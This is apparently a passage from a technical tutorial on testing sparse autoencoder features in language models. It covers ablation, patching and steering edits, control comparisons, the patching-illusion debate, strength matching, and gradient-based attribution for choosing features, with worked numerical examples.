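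In other cases only one explanation may be right, but the tests haven't shown which. The experimenter should report every explanation that fits the results and suggest a text that would distinguish them. In the "cat" case, an experimenter who had tested only sentences about cats should have reported both the animal and the letters as explanations, and suggested "Copycat killer" as the next test. After that test, the experimenter should no longer have listed the animal explanation as equally likely.

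For the sticker feature, the evidence supports "first-person planning phrases" better than "reasoning". But the paraphrase removed the narration along with the phrases, so the feature could be responding to either. Testing it on a planning text with none of the usual words, such as "Subtraction seems right here; better check the total before answering", would help separate these two explanations.

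## How should an intervention on a feature be designed?

Suppose a feature is active on plural subjects, and an experimenter suspects that the model uses it to choose "are" over "is". To test this, the experimenter changes the feature's activation and measures the effect on the model's choice of verb. The result depends on the size of the change, the tokens where the experimenter makes it and the output the experimenter measures. Whether the effect counts as large depends on what the experimenter compares it with.

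### Four edits

The common interventions all add a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the model's activation. They differ only in the multiple:

| Intervention | Edit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $h \leftarrow h - z_f\, d_f$ | Does the output change if the feature is inactive? |
| Mean ablation | $h \leftarrow h + (\mu_f - z_f)\, d_f$ | Does it matter that the feature differs from its average here? |
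| Patching | $h \leftarrow h + (z_f^{\text{donor}} - z_f)\, d_f$ | Does the feature's difference between two inputs matter? |
| Steering | $h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, d_f$ | Can this direction produce the output at strength α? |

Here $\mu_f$ is the feature's average activation over a dataset. The donor is the input that supplies the new activation, and the recipient is the input whose activations change.

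Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer mean ablation to zero ablation because an activation of zero has no special meaning in most parts of a model. Zero does have a special meaning for an SAE feature, because the feature is inactive on most tokens. The mean may even be a value that the feature can never take. For example, a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 2 is either at zero or above 2, but its mean could be 0.1. The two ablations are nearly the same edit for a rare feature like this, but they can differ a lot for a feature that is active on most tokens. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) therefore treats zero and mean ablation as two doses of one intervention.

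Patching lets the experimenter choose which property to change. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language, while patching from an Italian translation does the reverse. But patching can't detect anything the two prompts share. For example, patching between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden won't reveal the part of the model that represents that the answer should be a country.

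### Which tokens, and what to do with the error term

A feature has a separate activation at every token, so an intervention can edit it at all tokens or only some. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ablates features wherever they are active, which suits a claim about what a feature does in general. Testing a claim about where the model keeps some information requires editing activations at particular tokens, but a small effect may only mean that the information is also elsewhere. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives the example of a movie review in which two words carry the sentiment. At layer 2, patching the whole activation at either word moved the answer about half as far as patching the entire layer, because the model could still read the other word.

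Whether to edit the last token is a separate decision, because the model computes its answer from that position. If the experimenter leaves it unedited, any effect of editing earlier tokens must reach the answer through attention in later layers. Patching also requires the donor and recipient prompts to line up token by token.

The experimenter can apply an edit of size δ in two ways. One is to add $\delta d_f$ to the activation, as in the table. The other is to change the code, decode it, and put the result in place of the activation:

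$$\hat{h} + \delta d_f = h + \delta d_f - (h - \hat{h})$$

Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction also deletes the error term, so the measured effect combines the effect of editing the feature with the effect of removing everything the SAE failed to capture. Adding the edit to the original activation is usually better. If the experimenter replaces the activation, the right comparison is with a run that uses the unedited reconstruction.

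### Which output to measure

A single logit can mislead, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between the logits of two candidate answers avoids this problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report how much of that difference an edit removes:

$$1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the edit}}{\text{logit difference before the edit}}$$

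In one experiment, GPT-2 had to supply the missing name in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The right name's logit was on average about 3.5 higher than the wrong name's, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely. An edit that removes half of this difference still leaves the right name nearly six times as likely. The model's answer therefore stays the same, and a score that counts changed answers would be zero.

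Counting changed answers is still useful because it shows whether an edit was strong enough to change the answer by itself. Neither measure detects an edit that makes both names unlikely, so the experimenter should also report how much the whole next-token distribution changed.

### Necessity, sufficiency and backups

An experimenter can remove a concept's information from a run that has it, which tests whether the model needs that information to give its answer. Adding the information to a run that lacks it tests whether it is enough to produce the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising, and show that they can disagree. Suppose an answer depends on two parts of the model, A and B:

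| | Remove A's information | Restore A's information |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | The answer breaks | Nothing changes |
| Either A or B is enough | Nothing changes | The answer returns |

A removal test can miss a part if another part can take over its role, and a restoration test can miss a part that works only together with another. Steering is closer to a restoration test, but it can use strengths that never occur when the model runs normally. It may therefore show that a direction *can* produce an output without showing that the model normally produces it that way.

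Real models contain components that can substitute for ablated ones. In GPT-2's circuit for the Mary and John task, some attention heads do little until an experimenter ablates the heads that normally copy the name, then take over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups compensate for about 70% of what an ablation removes. If a component normally adds 2 logits to the right answer, ablating it might therefore lower that answer's logit by only 0.6. The effect is still visible, but it understates the component's contribution by a factor of more than three.

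*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components by removing the primary ones and then checking which of the remaining ones have become more important. The same procedure would work for features. If ablating a feature has little effect, the experimenter can ablate it together with other features that carry the same concept. A large joint effect would mean that the model uses the information but doesn't depend on that one feature.

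### Controls

Any sufficiently large change to an activation will affect the output, so the experimenter needs to know what a comparable but irrelevant change would do. The simplest control is a random direction. Since $d_f$ has length one, the matching edit is

$$h \leftarrow h + |\delta|\, r$$

where $r$ is a random vector of length one. If this edit changes the answer as much as the feature does, the feature's meaning probably has nothing to do with the effect. This control is easy to beat, however. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction that the model reads.

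An unrelated feature is a stronger control, especially if it is active on the same token. Cho and colleagues drew their controls from the same SAE and accepted only features whose average activation was between half and twice that of the tested feature. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies the same idea to blocks of a vision model. Its control edits have the same size and position as an ablation but are unrelated to what the block computed. These controls showed that how the rest of the model compensates for an ablated block depends on the block's content, not just on the size of the change.

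The experimenter should also measure an output that the intervention ought to leave unchanged. For example, intervening on a feature for plural subjects should affect the choice between "is" and "are" but not the choice between present and past tense.

When steering is strong, it is essential to check the quality of the text as well as whether it contains the concept. Transformer layers rescale an activation to a standard size before processing it, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else. If the added vector is twice as long as the original activation $h$ and perpendicular to it, the original content shrinks to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 45%, of its size. The text may then mention the concept constantly and make little sense. To guard against this, the AxBench benchmark has a language model give each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and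 reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so any rating of zero makes it zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 0.5 scores 1.0, although its ordinary average is 1.5. AxBench also uses one set of instructions to choose the steering strength and another to score the result.

### Does the edit change only its target?

The RAVEL test described earlier, in which an edit should move Paris to Japan but leave its language as French, turns the check on unrelated outputs into a score. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, average two rates:

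$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

Cause is the share of prompts where the edit changes the target attribute to the donor's value, and Iso is the share of prompts about *other* attributes where the answer stays the same. Editing more features generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

The test averages two rates: Cause, how often an edit changes the target attribute as intended, and Iso, how often it leaves other attributes unchanged. On Llama2-7B, with entities that the methods hadn't seen in training, an early SAE design scored 48.6% and replacing the entire activation scored 40.5%. The best method scored 60.1%, using a subspace that Huang and colleagues had trained on labelled examples to raise both rates. An edit that does nothing scores 50%, higher than the SAE or full replacement, because the test uses prompts that the model already answers correctly, which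 gives the edit a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1. Experimenters should report both rates, because the average alone can't distinguish an edit that also changes other attributes from one that has no effect.

Low isolation can also result from links between concepts in the model itself. All five supervised methods had difficulty separating country from language, and latitude from longitude. If an intervention makes the model place Paris in Japan, its answer about the language spoken there may also change, because a city's language depends partly on its country. An output should therefore count as "unrelated" only if a change in the concept gives no reason for that output to change.

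### The patching illusion

An edit can pass all these tests and still work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that computes $y = x$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero. We can patch along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the first two units, from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, as it would be if the patch had copied the signal. The output changes because the patch adds half of the difference in the first unit to the second unit, which is normally zero.

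Something similar happened in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer. They applied it to an MLP layer that earlier work had found to play almost no part in the Mary and John task. In GPT-2, at least three quarters of an MLP layer's dimensions have no effect on what the layer writes to the residual stream, so the researchers could split the learned direction into a disconnected part and a connected part:

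| Part of the MLP activation to patch | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |

Patching the learned direction had a large effect, but patching the whole layer slightly favored the original answer. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch created a new pathway.

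Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They attribute the effect to the geometry of representations, since activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore. They also think that changing 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov et al. had anticipated this objection in the original paper. Circuits often have several components that push in the same direction, and three components with this much effect would together change the answer.

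Wu and colleagues' main argument is that the test for illusions also rejects the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is genuine. Patching along only the connected part of that unit's direction, without rescaling it to length one, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The genuine direction keeps only 20% of its effect, while the illusory one keeps 40%. They say that rescaling would strengthen their case, but the patch then gives the full output of 5 for both directions, because only one direction in this small network affects the output. The test therefore can't separate the two directions with or without rescaling, which supports Wu and colleagues' point, though for a different reason. The test should be more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP layer can write to 768 dimensions.

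Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest a simpler check, comparing the effect of patching the direction with the effect of patching the *whole* activation at the same place. They prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts has the opposite sign. In the toy network, patching the illusory direction and patching the third unit each raise the output by 4, while patching the remaining direction, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, lowers it by 4. These effects add up to 4, which is the effect of patching the whole activation.

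In Tanyel and Ayvaz's movie review example, patching a direction trained by DAS at one verb moved the answer by 86% of the full difference between the two inputs, while patching the entire activation there moved it by 10%. Most of the excess came from the training objective, which kept rewarding larger effects, and disappeared when they trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect instead. They recommend reporting the ratio of the two effects, and not treating a direction's effect as evidence that the model uses a location if patching the whole activation there does nothing. Comparing the two effects would have revealed the problem in the GPT-2 case but not in the toy network, where the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

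SAE features are less exposed to this problem because ordinary SAE training doesn't reward effects on the output, but they can still have it. A feature reads through its encoder and writes through its decoder, so it could respond to variation that doesn't affect the model's output and write along a direction that does. Searching thousands of features for the one with the largest effect also reintroduces selection for large effects.

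### Comparing interventions of different strength

Two edits may have different effects only because one is stronger. A strength control sets which quantity to hold equal between them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, tested how much this choice matters. They kept the language model, the dictionary and a group of 6 or 12 features the same, and changed only the code.

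Their main task used pairs of sentence openings like "The pilot near the trees" and "The pilots near the trees", which call for "is" and "are". At each token *t* of the recipient, apart from the start marker and the last token, they added

$$v_t = \sum_{f \in G} \big(z_{f,t}^{\text{donor}} - z_{f,t}^{\text{recipient}}\big)\, d_f$$

where $G$ is the feature group. This keeps the error term and all other features. In the reference version, the codes came from the SAE's own encoder. The alternative kept the same active features but refitted their activations to minimise reconstruction error, with no negative values. Both codes describe the activation, but they give different patches.

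The researchers then rescaled the alternative patch to match the reference in one of four ways:

| Control | What it holds equal | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Total norm | Length of the whole patch, across all tokens | One per input |
| Positionwise norm | Length of the patch at each token | One per token |
| Full output | Shift in next-token probabilities (KL divergence) | One per input |
| Answer-excluded output | The same shift, ignoring the two answer tokens | One per input |

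They measured how far each patch moved the logit difference towards the donor's answer. The gap was the absolute difference between this movement and the reference patch's. They counted the answer as transferred if the donor's answer had the higher logit after the patch.

The main comparison used 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B and an analysis fixed in advance. The reference patch transferred the answer on 175 inputs. After total-norm matching, the alternative patch failed on 11 of those 175 and succeeded on one other input, with an average gap of 0.181 logits. After full-output matching, it succeeded on the same 175 inputs, and the average gap was 0.021 logits. A researcher who matched norms might conclude that the features' effects differ between the two codes, while one who matched outputs would conclude that they agree.

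Full-output matching also gave smaller average gaps than total-norm matching on five earlier sets of inputs, but it wasn't always the best control. In a second task, where "male" or "female" earlier in the sentence determines "himself" or "herself", the gaps on 24 inputs were 0.012 for positionwise matching, 0.047 for full-output matching and 0.085 for total-norm matching. The patches from the two codes were nearly parallel, but their length was spread differently over the tokens, and one multiplier for the whole patch can't correct that difference.

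Output matching uses part of the result to set the strength of the patch. Suppose "is" and "are" were the only possible next tokens. If the reference patch lowered the probability of "is" from 0.8 to 0.4, the KL divergence would be about 0.33. Any other patch that lowered "is" and had the same divergence would also bring it to 0.4, so the effects would agree by construction. Real models have many other tokens, which makes the link looser. Ignoring the two answers when matching doesn't reliably solve the problem. On the new Llama inputs, the gap rose slightly to 0.029 logits and two transfers were lost. In the "himself" task, the gaps were larger with this control than with no rescaling.

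Output matching also requires running the model on the input being tested, often many times, to find the multiplier. Zhang and colleagues tried choosing one multiplier from other sentences instead. They tested this with a more extreme alternative code, whose patch they had rotated away from the reference without changing its length at any token. In Gemma-2-9B, the average gap fell only from 0.876 to 0.704 logits, and the gap grew on 216 of 346 inputs. They therefore treat output matching as a diagnostic that measures how much disagreement remains once overall strength is equal. It doesn't predict how an edit will behave at a strength chosen in advance. And since the reference is only what the encoder produces, a code that agrees with it isn't necessarily correct.

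The choice also matters for ordinary controls. A random edit with the same norm as the feature's edit tests whether the model is more sensitive to the feature than to a random direction. Enlarging the random edit until it shifts the output equally tests whether the feature specifically affects the predicted answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues matched their random features by the size of the output shift. Both tests are reasonable, and experimenters should report which one they used.

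### Are single-token features necessary?

Features that respond to one word and its variants are the simplest to test, because their expected effect is obvious. Cho and colleagues zero-ablated such features at every layer in seven combinations of language model and SAE. In 178 of the 208 layers, this lowered the logit of the feature's own token significantly more than ablating control features with similar activation did.

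The test shows that these features matter more than their controls, but "necessary" is a strong word for them because the test doesn't show that the model fails without them. Removing features for numbers lowered their token's logit by an average of 0.52. Removing features for ordinary nouns, which make up about half of all the features, lowered it by only 0.06, which reduces the token's odds by about 6%.

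In Gemma-2-2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as ablations in the first quarter, but early ablations changed the layers that followed much more. An experimenter who measured only the final logit could wrongly dismiss an early feature.

The results also differed between SAE collections. Cho and colleagues found that after an ablation, the token's rank in that layer's own predictions stayed within twice its original value for 62–71% of features in Gemma 2 models and for 96–98% with the LlamaScope SAEs. They conclude that other features make up for the missing one in LlamaScope, but a weak ablation would also leave the rank unchanged, even without compensation. In the tests at every layer, they also used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, so the language model could explain part of the difference. Either way,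 their advice to repeat an ablation whenever one changes SAE is sound.

### Editing several units at once

Many behaviours probably depend on more than one feature, and testing each one separately may not predict the effect of editing them together. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) studied this with neurons in attention heads instead of SAE features. The method adds a chosen amount to each of a few neurons, anywhere in the model, so that the model performs a task such as translating a word without instructions or examples.

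They first ranked neurons by using gradients to estimate each neuron's separate effect. Even among the top 16 for translation into French, some lowered the logit of the right answer. When they edited pairs, the best strength differed between the two neurons. Their full method therefore revises the choice of neurons and all the strengths together, over up to 50 steps. With 64 neurons, it reached average accuracies of 0.86 to 0.98 on new examples, depending on the model and type of task. Using the initial ranking with one shared multiplier gave 0.53 to 0.74. Spreading the edits over several layers helped most when they edited few neurons. With 64 or more, editing a single layer could also work well.

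For SAE features, this suggests testing a group together, without assuming that the same strength suits every feature. But Ernst and colleagues searched for edits that are sufficient to produce a behaviour, and such a search can find mechanisms the model doesn't normally use. Showing that the model normally uses these units would also require removing them from runs in which it performs the task without the edits.

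### A worked specification

Here is a complete plan for testing the plural feature from the start of this section. The numbers are illustrative, and the experimenter should choose the actual values before running anything.

**Hypothesis.** In Gemma-2-9B, feature *f* at layer 20 encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and the model uses this feature to predict "is" or "are".

The prompts are 200 pairs of sentences like the two about the pilot. Each of 50 sets of nouns supplies four pairs, and no noun appears in more than one set. The second noun is singular in half the pairs and plural in the rest. The experimenter uses other sentences to pick the feature, drops pairs that don't line up token by token or that the model gets wrong, and reports how many remain.

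**Edits.** To test necessity, the experimenter patches the feature from the singular sentence into the plural one:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \big(z_{f,t}^{\text{singular}} - z_{f,t}^{\text{plural}}\big)\, d_f$$

The experimenter swaps the two sentences to test sufficiency. Both edits cover every token from the subject to the second-to-last token, keep the error term and use no multiplier.

The outcome is the change in the logit difference ("are" minus "is"). The experimenter divides the average change by the average change from patching the whole activation at the same tokens. If patching the whole activation has no clear effect, the test is uninformative, because the model isn't using the subject's number at those positions.

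**Controls.** The experimenter replaces $d_f$ in turn with 20 random directions and the directions of 20 unrelated features, keeping the length the same at each token. The experimenter also measures tense, the unrelated output, as the log odds of "is" or "are" against "was" or "were".

To pass, each edit must produce at least 20% of the whole activation's effect, in the predicted direction, and a larger effect than any of the 40 controls. It must also change tense less than a quarter as much as it changes grammatical number.

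Three results would count against the hypothesis. If both edits fall clearly short of 20%, the hypothesis is wrong for these prompts. If only the sufficiency edit passes, the feature can influence the verb but the model doesn't depend on it, and a joint ablation could test for a backup. If the edits change tense as much as number, the feature isn't specific to number.

Suppose patching the whole activation moves the answer by 4 logits, so the pass mark is 0.8 logits. The necessity edit moves it by 0.3 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across noun sets. With 50 sets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.44. The effect is significantly different from zero, but it counts against the hypothesis because the whole interval is below the pass mark.

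## Which features are worth intervening on?

The test of the plural feature starts with a feature the experimenter has already picked. Researchers often pick features by how closely their activations correlate with a behaviour, because they can compute this for a whole dictionary from ordinary text. But a feature can correlate perfectly with a behaviour and have no effect on it.

### A perfect correlation with no effect

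Suppose two features have equal activations, $x_1 = x_2$, on every natural text, and the model's output is $x_2$. The first feature correlates perfectly with the output, and regressing the output on $x_1$ gives a slope of 1, but editing $x_1$ alone does not change the output.

As long as the two activations are equal, models that compute $x_1$, $3x_1 - 2x_2$ and $2x_2 - x_1$ give exactly the same outputs. Raising $x_1$ alone by one would change those outputs by 1, 3 and −1, respectively. So no statistic based only on natural activations and outputs can reveal the size of the effect or even its sign, however much text we collect.

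Guo and colleagues use the same two-coordinate example and prove a general version. Running a model on natural text shows only how it responds to combinations of activations that occur there. If an edit moves the activations along a direction in which they never naturally vary, those observations are compatible with any first-order effect of the edit. This limit applies to correlations, differences in average activation, significance tests and probes.

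In their experiments, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the activations varied, partly because they compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so activations within a group could vary in at most ten directions. Larger samples would cover more directions, but two features that almost always occur together would still be hard to tell apart.

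### Intervention attribution

An experimenter who can run the model doesn't have to infer an edit's effect from natural text. Let $F(h)$ be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, where $h$ now stands for the activations at all tokens. The gradient $\nabla F(h)$ gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. If an intervention adds $\Delta(h)$ to the activations, its intervention attribution is

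$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\big]$$

where the average runs over prompts. When the edit ablates feature $f$ to zero, each prompt contributes

$$-\sum_t z_{f,t}\; d_f \cdot \nabla_t F$$

where $\nabla_t F$ is the gradient at token $t$. Both formulas describe a specific edit and a specific output, so a feature has no single attribution of its own.

Interpretability researchers already used such estimates under the name attribution patching. As Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *AtP*, two ordinary runs and one backward pass give an estimate for every component of the model, whereas real patching needs a separate run for each. In a 70-billion-parameter model with a prompt of 1,024 tokens, patching every neuron at every token would take 2.7 billion runs. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components by the estimate and then patching the highest-ranked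 ones to remove false positives.

### Why a probe gives a different answer

Guo and colleagues compare the attribution with the prediction of a linear probe. The probe regresses the output on the activation's component along $d_f$ at the last token, then multiplies the slope by the average change that the edit makes there. They prove that the difference between the two numbers splits exactly into three terms:

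$$\text{probe} - \text{attribution} = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}$$

The Stein residual appears when the output is a curved function of the activations. Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 equally often and the output is its cube. The line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both. Similarly, when an SAE feature's effect levels off as the feature gets stronger, differences in output between prompts don't match the effect of a small change to the feature on one prompt.

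The omitted-variable term covers anything that varies with the probe's signal but that the edit doesn't change, as in the example of two equal features. Splitting and absorption can produce it by spreading a concept over several correlated features. It also arises between tokens. For example, a feature might be active on "Turkey" but inactive at the end of the prompt. A probe that reads only the last token then predicts that ablating the feature has no effect, even if the model's answer depends on it. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the features FDFI selected had a non-negligible attribution but a probe prediction of zero or nearly zero.

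The covariance between edit and gradient matters for ablation because the size of the edit differs between prompts. Ablating a rare feature affects only the prompts where it is active, and the model may be unusually sensitive to it on those prompts. Suppose an activation is 0 or 2 equally often and the output is a quarter of its square. When the activation is 2, the edit is −2 and the gradient is 1, so their product is −2. When the activation is 0, there is no edit and the product is 0. The attribution is the average of these products, −1. The probe multiplies the average edit, −1, by a slope of ½ and predicts −½.

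In this last example, the probe matches the actual ablation. The output falls from 1 to 0 on half the inputs, an average change of −½, and the attribution overshoots because the gradient shrinks on the way from 2 to 0. So when a probe and an attribution differ, only real interventions can show which is wrong.

### How well gradients predict real interventions

Guo and colleagues ran such interventions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, adding numbers and giving antonyms.

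They first steered with the features that had the largest probe slopes. The attribution was closer to the measured effect than the probe slope was for all 380 combinations of feature and task. The typical slope was 130 to 400 times as large as the effect and had the wrong sign in 21–50% of cases, depending on the model. However, these steering steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and a gradient is almost certain to be accurate for changes that small.

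Ablating one feature at a time was a harder test, because the feature's activation determined the size of the edit. Among ablations with a nonzero effect, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Probes fitted to averages over all the prompt's tokens rarely predicted zero, but they still typically overstated the attribution by a factor of 3 to 18 and differed from it in sign for 16–54% of features.

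In the "Turkish" example, ablating the top-ranked feature made an edit four times as large as ablating the 23rd, but moved the probability of "Turkish" only from 0.349 to 0.353. In the study's standardised units, the gradient predicted a change of 0.012 for the top-ranked feature, and the measured change was 0.015. For the 23rd, the predicted change was 0.224 and the measured change was 0.201.

To see whether attribution helps with choosing features, the researchers took 28 combinations of model and task and counted how often each method's first choice was the candidate with the largest steering effect per unit of strength. They measured strength in standard deviations of the activation's component along the feature, or as a multiple of the feature's highest activation:

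| Ranked by | One standard deviation | One maximum activation | Five maximum activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| FDFI score | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Probe slope | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Random choice (expected) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Attribution is a good guide at ordinary intervention strengths but little better than chance at extreme ones. In a separate comparison on prompts not used for selection, ablating up to ten features chosen by attribution changed the answer more than ablating features chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes. This held for every model and task. The advantage over FDFI was less certain because results varied a lot between tasks.

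These comparisons favour features with large effects, as attribution does, but a large effect can be an artefact. In the models with massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied, the features with the largest ablation effects were often ones that cancelled each other's errors. A feature with high attribution therefore still has to pass the controls for specificity.

### Where gradient estimates fail

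A gradient describes the model's response to a very small change, so it can miss effects that appear only after a larger one. Kramár and colleagues found this problem in attention. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two positions and gives one a weight of 0.999. The weight hardly responds to small changes in the underlying score. If editing a component lowers that score by 10, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by about 0.01, but it actually falls to 0.04. An experimenter who relied on the gradient would discard the component as unimportant.

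Measuring the probability of an answer causes the same problem when the model is almost certain, because the probability then barely changes when the logits do. The difference between two logits doesn't level off like this.

Estimates can also fail when a component affects the output by two routes that nearly cancel. If one route adds 1.0 to the output and the other subtracts 0.9, the total effect is 0.1. Overestimating the second route by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues reduce both problems by recomputing the attention weights exactly and by repeating the estimate while removing the gradient through one layer at a time.

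Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measure the curvature that a gradient ignores. For an edit δ, the estimate is $\delta \cdot \nabla F$ and the largest missing part is usually $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Their reliability score divides the size of the missing part by the size of the estimate:

$$R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\delta \cdot \nabla F|}$$

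A reliability score near 1 means the error in the gradient estimate may be as large as the estimate itself. In GPT-2's task with Mary and John, one attention head had the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765, but its gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32. Adding the missing term, which takes one more backward pass, raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. For very large edits, this correction can overshoot. On the same task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47%, while splitting the edit into five smaller steps instead lowered the error to 18%.

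Gradient estimates seem to work better for SAE features. Zhang and Wang patched about 2,500 features at each of two GPT-2 layers and found correlations above 0.999 between the estimated and true effects. The estimates may not work as well in other models. In Guo and colleagues' single-feature ablations, the correlation averaged over tasks was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama but below 0.6 in both Gemma models.

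Adding up estimates for many features is even riskier. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, Guo and colleagues ablated ten features chosen by FDFI and, separately, ten chosen by attribution. The summed gradients predicted both times that "Italian" would become more likely, but its probability fell from 0.622 to 0.562 with the FDFI features and to 0.593 with the attribution features.

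### Input scores and output scores

For steering, an experimenter can also test each candidate directly with a cheap trial. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, start from the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model predict them. They amplify it on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

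$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\, p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

One feature in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "primary" and promotes the same word, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Strong steering with this feature made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature in a late layer that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

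Across 100 random features per layer in two Gemma models, input scores were high in early layers and output scores were high in late layers. Few features scored high on both. Discarding features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average number of promoted tokens in a steered text by about 0.4, from a starting average of 0.5–0.6. Discarding random features did not change the average.

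Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test, in which SAEs had done badly:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The reported two- to threefold improvement is relative to AxBench's published scores, and much of it came from repeating the experiment. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered run, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered average also covers only concepts whose features passed, while the other methods were tested on every concept. The result supports checking a feature's output before steering with it, but it doesn't show that SAEs can steer towards any given concept as well as supervised methods can.

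Later work combines both kinds of evidence. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) keeps the 300 features that activate more often on task prompts than on neutral ones by the widest margin, then drops those that barely change next-token probabilities on other prompts when steered. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that selecting the features with the best statistical scores works poorly for steering. It suggests adding features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the concept, since feature splitting may have divided the concept among them.

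### Learning a direction from gradients

An experimenter who knows the concept in advance can construct a direction for it instead of searching a dictionary. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compares ways of doing this on ten language models and 15 tasks. Each task supplies pairs of answers to the same text, such as "he" and "she". One method inserts each answer into the text and averages the difference between the resulting activations. Another leaves the answer out, computes the gradient of the loss for each answer, and averages the difference between the gradients.

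Activations gave the best directions for detecting a concept, and gradients gave the best ones for changing the model's answer. The strongest interventions used gradients with respect to the model's weights and edited those weights. But interventions using gradients with respect to activations edited the same place as the activation method and still had about twice its effect, as long as the researchers could choose the layer.

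Token position explains part of this. The activation method reads the model's state after "she" has appeared, while an intervention has to act before the model predicts "she". The gradient method uses the earlier position, and it also takes the gradient of the same output that the intervention test measures.

Intervening on SAE features had the weakest effect of all. It changed the probability of the target answer by an average of 5 percentage points at strengths that left general language modelling almost intact. Selecting features by their activations before the answer raised this to 7.5 points. However, Drechsel and Herbold picked each SAE feature for its ability to detect the concept, and the results above suggest that this is the wrong criterion for intervention. A fairer test would select SAE features by attribution or output score.

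### Searching a large dictionary

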